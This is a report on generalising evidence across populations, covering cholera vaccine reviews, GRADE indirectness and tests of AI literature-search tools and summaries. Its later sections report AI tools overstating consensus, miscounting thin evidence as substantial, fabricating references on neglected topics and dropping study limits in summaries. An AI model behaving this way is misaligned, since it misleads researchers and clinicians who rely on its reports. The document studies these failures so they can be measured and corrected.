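If the effect in over-65s could lie anywhere from a harm of 5 points to a benefit of 10, the average benefit in the target population could lie anywhere from 1 to 10 points. Statisticians call these limits bounds. A larger trial in under-65s wouldn't narrow this range, because it comes from the lack of data on over-65s and not from chance. Its width is the over-65s' share of the target population times the width of the range assumed for them, or 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. If only 10% of the target population were over 65, the bounds would be 8.5 and 10, and the missing data would matter little for the average.

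The bounds are only as good as the range of effects assumed for older people. With an untreated risk of 20%, the treatment could at best remove all 20 points of risk and at worst make everyone ill, a harm of 80 points. Using those limits gives a range from a harm of 44 points to a benefit of 16, so almost all the useful information in "1 to 10" comes from the judgement that extreme effects in older people are implausible. Readers need to see that judgement to dispute it.

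A wide range can still support a decision. On average, treating everyone is better than treating no one unless the treatment harms over-65s by more than about 6.7 points. But the health service could also treat only under-65s, which is certain to give an average benefit of 4 points across the whole population. Whether to treat over-65s as well depends entirely on the missing evidence about how the treatment affects them.

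Instead of making a single guess or reporting the widest bounds, researchers can vary the assumed difference between trial participants and everyone else and report how much the result changes. *A Sensitivity Analysis Framework Using the Proxy Pattern–Mixture Model* presents one such method, which requires only aggregate figures, not individual data, about the target population.

### Two cholera trials and their average

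The same problem arises between studies. *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, a Cochrane review by Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues (2024), pooled two large trials of two doses of the vaccine Shanchol. After two years, the risk ratio was 0.24 in Kolkata (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.30) and 0.55 in Dhaka (0.41 to 0.74), so the vaccine prevented about 76% of cholera cases in Kolkata and 45% in Dhaka. The pooled risk ratio was 0.36, which means 64% of cases were prevented.

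That pooled figure describes neither trial, since it lies above Kolkata's entire confidence interval and below Dhaka's. It fell between the two intervals because the trials had almost equal weight.

Reviewers often describe such disagreement with I-squared, the percentage of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than chance. Here it was 95%. Very large trials leave so little room for chance that even a modest difference between their effects can produce a high I-squared. Both cholera trials found a clear benefit, but Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues lowered the certainty of the evidence by one level, to moderate, because they couldn't explain why the effects differed in size.

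The pooled estimate's own confidence interval, 0.16 to 0.81, concerns the average over settings. A health ministry in a third city wants to know what the vaccine might do there, and for this statisticians use a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall. The usual formula, applied to the logarithms of the risk ratios, is:

*pooled estimate ± t × √(variance of the true effects between studies + squared standard error of the pooled estimate)*

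The multiplier *t* comes from a statistical distribution with two fewer degrees of freedom than there are studies. With two trials, that leaves zero, so the formula gives no answer. If we treat the two trials' estimate of the between-study variance (0.33) as exact, *t* becomes 1.96 and the interval runs from 0.09 to 1.44, or from a 91% reduction in cholera to a 44% increase. The interval is this wide because two results give very little information about how much a third might vary, not because anyone expects the vaccine to cause cholera.

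The designs of the two trials give a better indication of why their results differ. The Kolkata trial was double-blind, and its control group received a placebo. In Dhaka, everyone knew who had received the vaccine, and the controls received nothing. Some people there also moved from vaccinated areas into unvaccinated ones, and vaccine coverage was diluted, which would both make the vaccine look weaker. The Dhaka figure may therefore be the better guide to the effect of a mass campaign in a crowded city, and the Kolkata figure to what the vaccine does for a person who takes it. The review's summary table lists a placebo as the comparator for both trials, so someone who reads only the table would miss one of the most likely explanations for the difference.

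A review's findings also depend on which results it combines. *Protection from killed whole-cell cholera vaccines* (Xu, Tiffany and colleagues, 2025) grouped results by time since vaccination and included two older trials of precursor vaccines. Its four estimates for the second year after vaccination ranged from 57% to 72% protection, with an I-squared of 0%. The Cochrane figure covers the first two years together.

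Length of follow-up matters for the same reason. In the Cochrane review, two doses of Shanchol prevented 37% of cases at one year, 64% at two years and 80% at five. These figures don't show that protection grows over time, because the five-year figure comes from Kolkata alone, where the vaccine had done better to begin with. Xu and colleagues estimated that protection in trials declines from 55% at one year to 40% at five.

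Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues also pooled two trials of another vaccine, Dukoral, and reported a risk ratio of 0.24 "at two-year follow-up" with high certainty. One trial followed military recruits for five months. The other followed a general population for two years and found a risk ratio of 0.39. I-squared was 96%, slightly higher than for Shanchol, yet they didn't lower the certainty rating. An AI research assistant that accurately repeated the review's headline result would tell a reader that Dukoral prevents 76% of cholera cases over two years, when the two-year trial found 61%.

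### A vaccine with no trials

The manufacturer of the cholera vaccine Shanchol decided to stop making it by the end of 2023, which left Euvichol and its near-identical successor, Euvichol-Plus, as the main vaccines for mass campaigns. In their review, Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues found no randomised trial of whether either one prevents cholera.

The reviewers judged it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results anyway because the vaccines are considered to produce comparable vibriocidal responses, meaning levels of blood antibodies that can kill cholera bacteria. They also noted that Shanchol and Euvichol came from the same formulation, with the same bacterial strains and procedures. Applying the results this way assumes that the products are exchangeable, and the shared formulation makes that far more plausible than a comparison of antibodies alone would. But the reviewers did not rate the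 certainty of this extension separately. In their plain-language summary, they also changed "comparable" to "equal in their ability to kill cholera bacteria", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

Xu and colleagues offer a partial test. They found three observational studies of Euvichol or Euvichol-Plus, from Zambia, Haiti and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with results broadly consistent with those for earlier vaccines. There was too little data to detect a difference reliably, so a moderately weaker vaccine could have produced similar results. In 2024 the World Health Organization approved Euvichol-S, a simplified version with only some of the strains, so the argument from an identical recipe doesn't cover it. No one had yet published an estimate of its protection.

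The assumption that worked reasonably well across brands fails across ages. Xu and colleagues estimated from trials that two doses gave 31% protection to children under five and 62% to everyone older, with confidence intervals that don't overlap. They suggest this could partly explain why observational studies found more protection than trials, because a median of 27.8% of cases in the trials were in children under five, compared with 16.7% in the observational studies.

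The reweighting formula can test that suggestion. Vaccine protection is a relative effect, so each group should be weighted by its share of cases, not its share of people. The trials' age mix gives 0.278 × 31 + 0.722 × 62, or about 53%, and the observational studies' mix gives about 57%. The actual figures one year after vaccination were 55% in the trials and 69% in the observational studies. By this rough estimate, age accounts for three or four of the 14 points. Most of the difference must have come from something else, such as protection from having vaccinated neighbours, or bias in the observational studies, most of which relied on people's own reports of whether they had taken the vaccine.

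### How GRADE judges indirectness

Reviewers seldom have the data for a formal reweighting, so they usually make a structured judgement. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), part of a series that reduces the GRADE system to its essentials, gives the most recent account of how to do this. Users first write down the population, intervention, comparator and outcome they care about, then compare each with those in the studies. For every substantial mismatch, they judge how likely the effect is to differ substantially. The more likely that is, the stronger the case for lowering the certainty of the evidence.

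Whether a result applies to other people depends on the study as investigators carried it out. If they planned to enroll all kinds of patients but recruited only low-risk ones, the study is direct evidence about low-risk patients only.

Guyatt and colleagues separate indirectness from inconsistency by whether the trials allow the groups to be compared. If some trials enrolled older people and others younger people, reviewers can test whether the effect differs by age. A companion paper, *Core GRADE 3* (2025), lists what reviewers should check to judge whether such a difference is credible: whether the comparison was made within trials or only between them, how small the P value is for a test of the difference, and whether researchers specified a few hypotheses in advance, including which group would benefit more. If the difference is credible, reviewers report each group separately, with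 its own certainty rating. The age difference for cholera vaccines does well on the first criterion because several studies measured protection in both age groups.

If nearly all the evidence comes from younger people, reviewers can't test whether the result holds for older people. They then have to reason from biology or from similar diseases, an approach Guyatt and colleagues call "less secure".

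Guyatt and colleagues advise that reviewers typically should not lower the certainty of evidence because the patients studied are somewhat older than the target population, differ in ethnicity, or have different additional illnesses. Their reason is that true subgroup effects of this kind are uncommon. In particular, people's initial risk seldom changes the relative effect, so a reader can apply the same relative effect to the target population's own initial risk. For example, a drug that cuts risk by a fifth would lower a 5% risk by 1 percentage point and a 30% risk by 6. Guyatt and colleagues make exceptions for patients who didn't follow the treatment, comparators that represent poor care, and surrogate outcomes, which are measurements such as a blood test that stand in for what patients care about.

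The default probably works well for most drugs, but trials are poor at finding exceptions to it. In the imagined trial with 1,000 participants, the treatment works five times as well in under-65s as in over-65s, yet a standard statistical test would detect that difference only about 16% of the time. Few subgroup effects have been confirmed partly because the subgroups were small. If the trials of the imagined treatment had included no over-65s, someone relying on the default would expect a benefit of 10 points in a population where it was really 5.2.

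Biological evidence can be enough to stop applying the results of good trials to new patients. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials showed that antibody treatments for covid-19 (casirivimab with imdevimab, and sotrovimab) reduced deaths, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant emerged, with changes to the part of the virus where the antibodies attach. There were no trials in patients with omicron, but the antibodies neutralised it far less well in laboratory tests. The WHO panel treated the old trials as very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs. The effect modifier was the virus, and the trials' participants were still as representative in age and sex as before.

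Indirect evidence can also fill a gap. Reviewers had only very low certainty evidence on whether mechanical heart valves cause more bleeding than animal-tissue valves in dialysis patients. Patients with mechanical valves need long-term blood thinners, so the reviewers pooled five randomised trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other populations. Bleeding was about three times as common with warfarin (confidence interval 1.46 to 6.13), and they rated this as moderate certainty after allowing for indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues consider it safer to use indirect evidence for harms than for benefits, since a drug's side effects are often similar whatever illness it treats. They cite the enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin against covid-19 as a warning about inferring benefits this way.

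When a guideline panel writes "no evidence in children", it often means that it found no trials in children. Guyatt and colleagues criticise panels that stop there when adult trials could support a cautious answer. An AI research assistant could make the same mistake, or the opposite one of presenting the adult result without saying it comes from adults.

### Should samples be representative?

Some epidemiologists reject the audits' assumption that samples should resemble the population. Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argued in *Why representativeness should be avoided* that scientists look for general statements about how causes work, and that narrow, well-controlled studies are the best way to find them. Researchers don't choose laboratory mice to represent all mice, and many good trials restrict who may enter.

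The *International Journal of Epidemiology* printed several replies. In their rebuttal, *When it comes to scientific inference*, Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) counted all three invited commentators on their side and quoted one of them, Elwood, on the danger of confusing statistical with scientific inference. However, one reply called it too strong to say that researchers should always avoid representative samples. The journal's editors went further in their own commentary, arguing that the value of representativeness depends on the question.

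The case against representativeness is strong when the aim is to find out whether an effect varies. *Redefining Representativeness of a Sample in Causal Terms* summarises the reasoning: several deliberately unrepresentative samples, such as one for each age group, can reveal an effect that a single pooled sample would hide. If the imagined trial enrolled 500 people from each age group instead of 90% under-65s, its chance of detecting the difference between the groups would rise from 16% to about 40%. Rothman, Hatch and Gallacher (2014) held to their position in *Representativeness is not helpful in studying heterogeneity of effects across subgroups* after Stang and Jöckel challenged them on effects that differ between groups, and the arithmetic supports them for small groups.

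Results from an unrepresentative group sometimes apply to other people. Much of the early evidence that smoking kills came from a study of British doctors, who were not typical of the public, but the conclusion has held for everyone else.

Their argument is weaker for questions about how common something is. A survey of doctors can't show how many people in a country smoke, and planners need that kind of number. Estimating an average effect raises a similar problem, because the average depends on each group's share of the target population. Those shares can come from a census, so the trial needn't be representative, but this works only for effect modifiers that researchers know about and have measured. A random sample of the target population gives the right average even if the effect modifiers are unknown.

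The editors' most serious objection was that relying on volunteers may produce false results in research on cause and effect, where representativeness supposedly doesn't matter. In a large American Cancer Society cohort, heavy drinkers had a lower risk of stroke, although alcohol raises blood pressure, a major cause of stroke. The editors suspected that heavy drinkers who volunteer for a health study are unusually healthy in other ways. They noted that only 5.5% of the people invited joined UK Biobank, a study of 500,000 people.

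Rothman, Hatch and colleagues (2016), in *Perils and potentials of self-selected entry to epidemiological studies and surveys*, accepted that selection can bias a study but denied that unrepresentative sampling is the underlying problem. The distinction is sound. A sample of doctors is unrepresentative, but comparing the smokers and non-smokers in it is fair if the two groups are otherwise alike. The drinkers' comparison fails because volunteering depended on both drinking and health. A reader can't tell which case applies from the sample's makeup alone, so an unrepresentative observational study deserves more suspicion than an unrepresentative randomised trial.

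Recent work focuses more narrowly on what researchers need to know to apply a result from one population to another. According to *Moving From Representativeness Toward Transportability*, researchers should identify and measure effect modifiers from the start. If they can't draw a random sample, they can choose participants to cover the differences they expect. Even a random sample of one population doesn't guarantee that a result will hold in another. In a cholera vaccine trial, a random sample of Dhaka would consist mostly of people who have lived with the disease for years. For places that hadn't reported cholera for several years, Xu and colleagues found estimates of protection only for the first year after vaccination, so nobody knows how long protection lasts there.

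## What do AI research assistants fail to find?

AI research assistants sometimes miss a published study of a group, so their summaries show a gap that isn't in the literature. To see how often this happens, testers need a literature whose contents they already know. They can then calculate a tool's recall, also called sensitivity, which is the share of the relevant papers it found.

### Searching for the Spanish plume

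*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) uses the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe thunderstorms in western Europe. Schultz had already led a review of this literature. His team searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the journals of the American and Royal Meteorological Societies for the exact phrase "Spanish plume", and collected 102 peer-reviewed articles from 1968 to 2023. Eighteen discuss the plume in some depth, and 84 only mention it in passing.

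In July and August 2026, the testers gave five tools the same prompt, which named the databases to search and asked for as many articles as possible. Three were chat assistants in their deep research modes. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its browser. The testers also ran the coding agents after signing in to the University of Manchester's library.

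| Tool | Company | Articles found, of 102 | After library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | OpenAI | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | Google | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web) | Anthropic | 7 | not tested |

Using several tools helped only a little. Codex missed 60 articles, and the other four tools found 15 of those, which brought the combined total to 57. The true total may be slightly higher because Gemini reported 35 articles but named only 16. Each tool found between 4 and 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth.

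With a library login, the coding agents found about four in five of the articles, so most of their earlier misses were due to lack of access. The login gave them subscriptions and got them past websites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate the two effects. Each tool ran only once per task, so chance may explain some of the differences between tools.

### Paywalls, blocks, abstracts and scans

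Wiley's platform holds 62 of the 102 articles, many of them behind a paywall. Codex found 21 of the 62 before the login and 53 after it. How much a tool misses because of paywalls could vary widely by field. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a research system that can read only open-access papers, and cites estimates that more than 80% of papers are open in astronomy and tropical medicine, about half in biomedicine, and less than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. UBC Wiki's *Artificial intelligence (AI) Search Tools Used in Literature Reviews and Comprehensive Searching*, a librarian's annotated list, includes a 2025 comparison in which five chatbots rarely retrieved paywalled sources.

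AI research assistants can also miss free papers when a website blocks automated visitors. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free a year after publication, but its site blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. The site didn't block Codex, which found eight. Google Scholar interrupted Codex with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and cut Claude Code off after 15 results.

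Some databases don't include full text, so a tool searching them can miss words that appear only in the body of a paper. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, which covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers the full text. This limit probably matters a lot for subgroups. A trial may report its results for people over 75 only in a table, so a search of abstracts for that age group would miss it.

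Scanned pages cause similar trouble because a text search can't match words in an image. For articles in the magazine *Weather* from before about 2005, Wiley supplies a description, a list of references and an image of the pages. The five tools found 2 of the 11 *Weather* articles from before 2005, compared with 7 of the 11 articles from the same period in other journals.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes AI agents that chose their own research problems from papers they had collected. They read more papers, across more fields, than the people running them could. But papers they couldn't reach contributed nothing to their work, and open problems stated only in those papers remained unsolved.

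### The missing middle

*AI Is Ruining Scholarship* (2026), a *Chronicle of Higher Education* essay by Mya Poe of Northeastern University and Dylan Dryer of the University of Maine, describes a "missing middle" in AI-written literature reviews. The reviews cited a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers from 2023 onwards, but little from the decades between. Poe and Dryer blamed publishers' paywalls. According to a news summary, Academica's *Gen AI's production of "missing-middle" literature reviews harms research*, they argue that such a review can't show the understanding of a field that new research needs. In medicine, the missing decades would include the main trials of many drugs that doctors still prescribe.

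The plume test supports part of this account. The five tools found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onwards (78%) but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). Four articles were from before 1995, too few to show whether the tools favour classics. The two they found are consistent with that, since one first described the mechanism and the other popularised the name.

Access explains much of the skew towards recent work. After the login, Codex found 72% of the articles from before 2000 and 74% of those from 2020 onwards, so its skew almost disappeared. Claude Code still found only 39% of the older articles, compared with 93% of the newer ones.

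A tool can also neglect articles from the middle of the publication period even when it has every paper, so better library access wouldn't fix this problem. The testers gave all 102 articles to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user uploads, and asked it to write a synthesis. It cited the oldest and newest articles more often than those in between.

### What the tools did with all 102 articles

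Codex and Claude Code also received the full set. Each of the three tools had to build a database with one row per article, write a synthesis on ten themes, and propose future research.

All three assistants recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume in depth. But Codex also classed 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Codex therefore counted 84 in-depth articles (the 18 plus 66 passing mentions). This kind of error can hide a gap in the evidence by making a little-studied question look well covered.

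The syntheses also overstated how far the articles agreed. The prompt allowed the tools to claim consensus only where the articles showed it, but NotebookLM still wrote of "absolute consensus". One of the two expert reviewers noted that all three tools sounded unusually confident when describing agreement. The reviewers, who didn't know which tool had written which text, rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. The prompt may partly explain the lower insight ratings, since it penalized unsupported statements and never asked for interpretation.

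One synthesis repeated a mistake from the literature. It described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do, but the original definition is warm, dry air above a moist layer. Checking the synthesis against its sources would not have revealed the mistake.

The tools did better at proposing research. Codex and Claude Code inferred gaps by comparing articles, and several of their ideas matched the human review's recommendations, such as tracing where the air comes from and studying plumes that produce no storms. NotebookLM attributed all four of the gaps it listed to the articles. All three tools also strayed into topics much broader than the plume.

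### Comparisons with completed reviews

Most other tests of AI search use medical reviews as their benchmark. *Artificial Intelligence and the Literature Search* (Adam, 2026), a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covers 18 studies of 22 search tools. Compared with search strategies developed by people, the tools had a median recall of 17%, ranging from 0% to 97%. Because the range is so wide, a good result on one topic does little to predict the result on another.

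Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, compared Elicit with the searches used in four completed reviews on vaping, physical activity, fertility treatment and breast reconstruction. Elicit is an AI research assistant that searches more than 126 million papers. Its recall averaged 39.5%, while the reviews' own searches averaged 94.5%.

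About 42% of the studies Elicit proposed were eligible, compared with about 8% of the records from the reviews' searches. But this comparison favours Elicit, because it had already screened its papers, while no one had yet screened the records from the reviews' searches.

Elicit ranks the 500 papers whose titles and abstracts best match the question, then screens them. Across the four comparisons, it missed a total of 125 of the 195 studies in the reviews.

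| Where Elicit lost the study | Studies |
|---|---|
| Not in the database it searches | 15 |
| In the database but not in the top 500, not open access | 25 |
| In the database but not in the top 500, open access | 51 |
| In the top 500, but Elicit's screening excluded it | 34 |

Ranking was the main obstacle here, rather than access as in the plume test. Elicit had 76 of the missing studies in its database but ranked them too low to screen. Two-thirds of the 76 were open access, and a paywall shouldn't have stopped Elicit from ranking the rest by title and abstract. Lau and Golder found this ranking step less transparent and harder to reproduce than a traditional database search. The screening threshold also excluded at least one eligible study, which scored 4.8 when it needed more than 4.8.

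Elicit also found 11 eligible studies that the reviews had missed. Four were randomised trials of fertility treatment that aren't in MEDLINE or Embase, two of the main medical databases.

Lau and Golder ran their searches in February and March 2025. Elicit added a search of the ClinicalTrials.gov register in July and keyword searches of PubMed, the free index of medical papers, in October. In its announcement of a newer review tool, Elicit reports 95% recall, which is about the same as the traditional searches in the four reviews and would still miss one study in 20.

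Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, tested ChatGPT-5, Elicit, Consensus, Scite and PubMed on questions about a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. ChatGPT-5 did best, and experts rated 90% of the papers it returned as relevant. But no tool returned 26 of the 59 studies in four published reviews. Only the top ten papers per query counted, so this shows what a busy clinician would see, not the most a tool could find. When asked for as many clinical studies as each review contained, ChatGPT-5 produced a list that overlapped with the reviews by 42%. A reader who checks only whether the listed papers are relevant would not notice the missing ones.

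Other assessments reach similar conclusions. Canada's Drug Agency compared three search tools, including Microsoft Copilot, with the searches for seven of its completed projects. According to the UBC Wiki list, the tools performed inconsistently, and the agency recommended using them for specific tasks. A 2026 scoping review, *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, found that language models can write search syntax but can't yet carry out a search reliably enough for a systematic review.

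### Which papers come up

AI tools tend to favour well-known papers. In the cardiology test, the median paper from ChatGPT-5 had 130 citations, compared with 31 for PubMed. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references from memory and concludes that they favour highly cited papers. The median citation count of a model's real references ranged from 359 to 1,133. Depending on the model, 77% to 92% of the real references were open access, although only about half of all papers in biomedicine, one of the four fields tested, are open access.

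The evidence on the age of papers is less consistent. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises experiments in which models preferred recent, highly cited papers from prestigious outlets. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) cites a study in which ChatGPT also preferred highly cited papers from well-known journals, but older ones.

AI models still favor certain papers when every paper is equally easy to find. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from three companies on 120 real papers about one machine-learning topic. The models received random sets of 30 papers and were asked to write short pieces citing at most ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors were invented, and the journals and citation counts were hidden. The most-cited tenth of the papers received 23% to 30% of all citations, compared with 15.6% for random choices.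 Each model left between 2 and 20 papers uncited, although each paper had appeared about 30 times.

The models mostly preferred the same papers, and even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the excess concentration. A user who consults several tools may therefore miss the same papers with each. Eight experts who chose from the same sets showed no comparable shared preference, but one of them completed 41 of the group's 53 tasks, so this is weak evidence about experts in general.

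*Who Gets Cited?* reports that bias by country is weaker in models' reference lists than in ordinary citation patterns, or even slightly corrected. For evidence gaps, the country a question concerns may matter more than the country of the study. Naser cites a study of 3,451 references from four models, in which the models fabricated more than 80% of references when the prompts referred to lower-income countries. In another study he cites, GPT-4o invented 28% to 29% of its references on less familiar disorders, such as body dysmorphic disorder, but only 6% on major depression. A model without a search tool may therefore fill a real gap with papers that don't exist.

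Tools that retrieve their sources mostly avoid inventing citations. Al Kalbani and colleagues found no invented articles in the five searches they scored, although a sixth, which they excluded because it used the benchmark's own data, produced one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites an audit that found no invented references among 1,814 from a system that checks its citations. These tools can still miss real papers.

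There is less evidence on language gaps. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, reviewed 34 papers on using language models to search and screen the literature. Most came from biomedicine, and four of the 14 papers on core search and recommendation systems included no formal measurement of retrieval performance. The reviewers also excluded papers that weren't in English or whose full text they couldn't get, so their survey shares the weaknesses of the tools it covers. But human reviewers can introduce a language gap too. In the vaping comparison, Elicit proposed three reviews that the human review's rules excluded because they weren't available in English.

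Formal reviewers look for grey literature, which consists of reports, theses and other documents that no journal has published. Reviewers searched trial registers and a grey literature database for the fertility review, and browsed the websites of relevant organisations for the physical activity review. Registers are especially useful because they can reveal trials whose results were never published. The comparisons above don't separately measure how much grey literature the AI tools miss, but one of the extra studies Elicit found on vaping was a report.

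### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

If many scientists rely on tools that favour well-known papers, they may end up working on the same topics. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the largest study of AI's effect on research topics. It used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million papers. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as others and receive nearly five times as many citations. But AI adoption shrinks the range of topics studied by 4.63% and engagement between scientists by 22%.

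*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) attributes the narrowing to a move towards areas rich in data. It warns that this move disadvantages researchers who work on important problems with little data. Those problems would probably include ones that affect the people and places research already neglects.

But "AI" in the *Nature* study covers many research uses besides finding papers, so the study isn't direct evidence about literature assistants. Scientists who use AI may also have differed from their colleagues before they adopted it.

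AI can also widen the range of subjects that scientists study. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, examined the effects of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures. They found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no such shift in early drug development. AlphaFold may have widened attention because it supplied new information, whereas a literature assistant can only draw on existing papers.

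*Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026) examines more directly how groups of AI agents choose what to read. Every agent received every abstract and could choose freely, but agents that could see others' choices selected fewer papers, and their groups covered a narrower range. A research assistant that displays citation counts or popular papers might have a similar effect on other AI systems that use it, though the experiment didn't test people.

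### Before reporting that no studies exist

An empty search result is weak evidence that no studies exist, especially if there could only be a few. Suppose three eligible studies exist and a search has a 17% chance of finding each, the median recall in Adam's figures. The chance that it finds none is 0.83 × 0.83 × 0.83, or 57%. That chance falls to 22% at Elicit's 39.5% recall and to about 0.02% at the completed reviews' 94.5%. These calculations assume that missing one study doesn't make missing another more likely. But studies of a neglected group may share an obstacle, such as an obscure journal or a foreign language, so a search could easily miss all of them.

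Nobody can measure recall directly for a new question, because that requires knowing which studies exist. Adam points out that testers can only evaluate automated searches retrospectively, against known studies. Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate. On breast reconstruction, Elicit found 12 of the review's 41 publications, or 29%. If it also found 29% of all the eligible publications, its total of 16 implies that about 55 exist. The two searches together found 45, so both may have missed about ten. The method fails when both searches find nothing, because there is no overlap to calculate from.

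A reader who gets an empty result therefore has to judge the search itself. By Adam's standard, a search should be comprehensive, or at least unbiased, and a person should be able to evaluate and reproduce it. In *Comprehensive Systematic and Scoping Review Searches and AI Tools*, Wills (2026) describes how she meets that standard by hand. She tests each search term, has another specialist check the strategy, translates it for each database and documents the methods.

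Running a chatbot again is no substitute for such documentation. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* repeated two prompts three times in each of six chat tools, and most gave very inconsistent citations. The tool has to save the details while it searches. Before it reports that no studies exist, it should have recorded:

- each source it searched, with the exact query, the date, and whether the search covered full texts or only abstracts
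- each source that blocked it, and relevant sources it didn't try, such as trial registers or databases in other languages
- how many records it retrieved, how many it screened, and why it excluded the closest matches
- each paper that looked relevant but whose full text it couldn't open

If the second or fourth list contains anything that could plausibly answer the question, the tool has only shown that it found no studies in the sources it could read. It should also test its search on a few papers already known to be relevant. If the search misses those, its failure to find others is weak evidence that none exist.

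*Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages* shows why it helps to have a list of the papers a tool couldn't open. For research on children and adolescents, Elicit ranked 5,000 records and advanced 20 to full-text screening, but it couldn't open ten of them. Working from that list, a reviewer checked the ten by hand, ruled out four from their titles and abstracts, and obtained the other six. None met all the criteria for direct evidence, though three were close enough to keep as related evidence. The ten were therefore left out of the direct evidence on a reviewer's judgment rather than because Elicit couldn't open them.

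## Do AI summaries of a study keep the limits its authors stated?

An AI research assistant can find the right paper and still leave out whom its results apply to. A trial report describes the patients, dose, comparator and length of follow-up, but a two-sentence summary has room for only some of these. To measure how often models omit such limits, researchers have a model summarize a single text and compare the summary with the original.

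Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, ran what they describe as the first systematic test. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 covered 200 abstracts, half from four leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The other 600 covered 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. An expert had already summarised each article for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*, so the models' summaries could be compared with human ones.

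Two specialists coded every text. They recorded a "generalized" conclusion if the results contained at least one of three features:

- a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- the present tense, because "the drug lowers blood pressure" reaches beyond the participants whose blood pressure it lowered
- a recommendation, such as "doctors should offer the drug", where the source only described a result

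A third researcher, who didn't know where each text came from, coded 100 of them again and mostly agreed with the first two.

One of the abstracts reported on dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. A weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's Llama 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for blood sugar control in young people with the disease. Its summary kept the population but added the word "safe" and left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo, the length of follow-up and the lack of effect on body mass index.

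### What the models wrote

The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts contained a generalized conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts contained one. The last column gives the results when the prompt also included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
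| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Subtracting the 20 abstracts gives the study's headline figure. For the three worst models (DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3), generalized conclusions were 26 to 73 percentage points more common in the summaries than in the source texts, depending on the model and the prompt.

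On the full-length articles, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this doesn't mean that nearly five times as many of the models' summaries had one. If 30% of the expert summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, about 68% of the models' summaries would have. The comparison included no Claude model. The experts were writing for other doctors, and Peters and Chin-Yee note that a university press office might have exaggerated more.

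They report that the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, but this does not show that there was no difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had twice as many generalized conclusions as the abstracts (40 against 20), with a P value of 0.064. ChatGPT-4.5 had nearly the same number, 41, with a P value of 0.047. They list it among the six models that overgeneralized, although its P value was above the 0.025 threshold they had set to allow for multiple tests. Claude's count also rose with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40.

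### How much of this is verb tense?

The coding can count a summary as overgeneralized even when it loses nothing important. One abstract reported that, among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer than no surgery. DeepSeek's summary kept the population, the comparator and the cautious word "associated", but changed "was" to "is". Peters and Chin-Yee list this change among their examples of overgeneralization.

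Changes in verb tense may account for the whole headline measure. The breakdown of changes by type covers the four older models, in eight combinations of model and prompt. In all eight, the number of summaries that introduced a generalized conclusion equals the number that moved from the past tense to the present.

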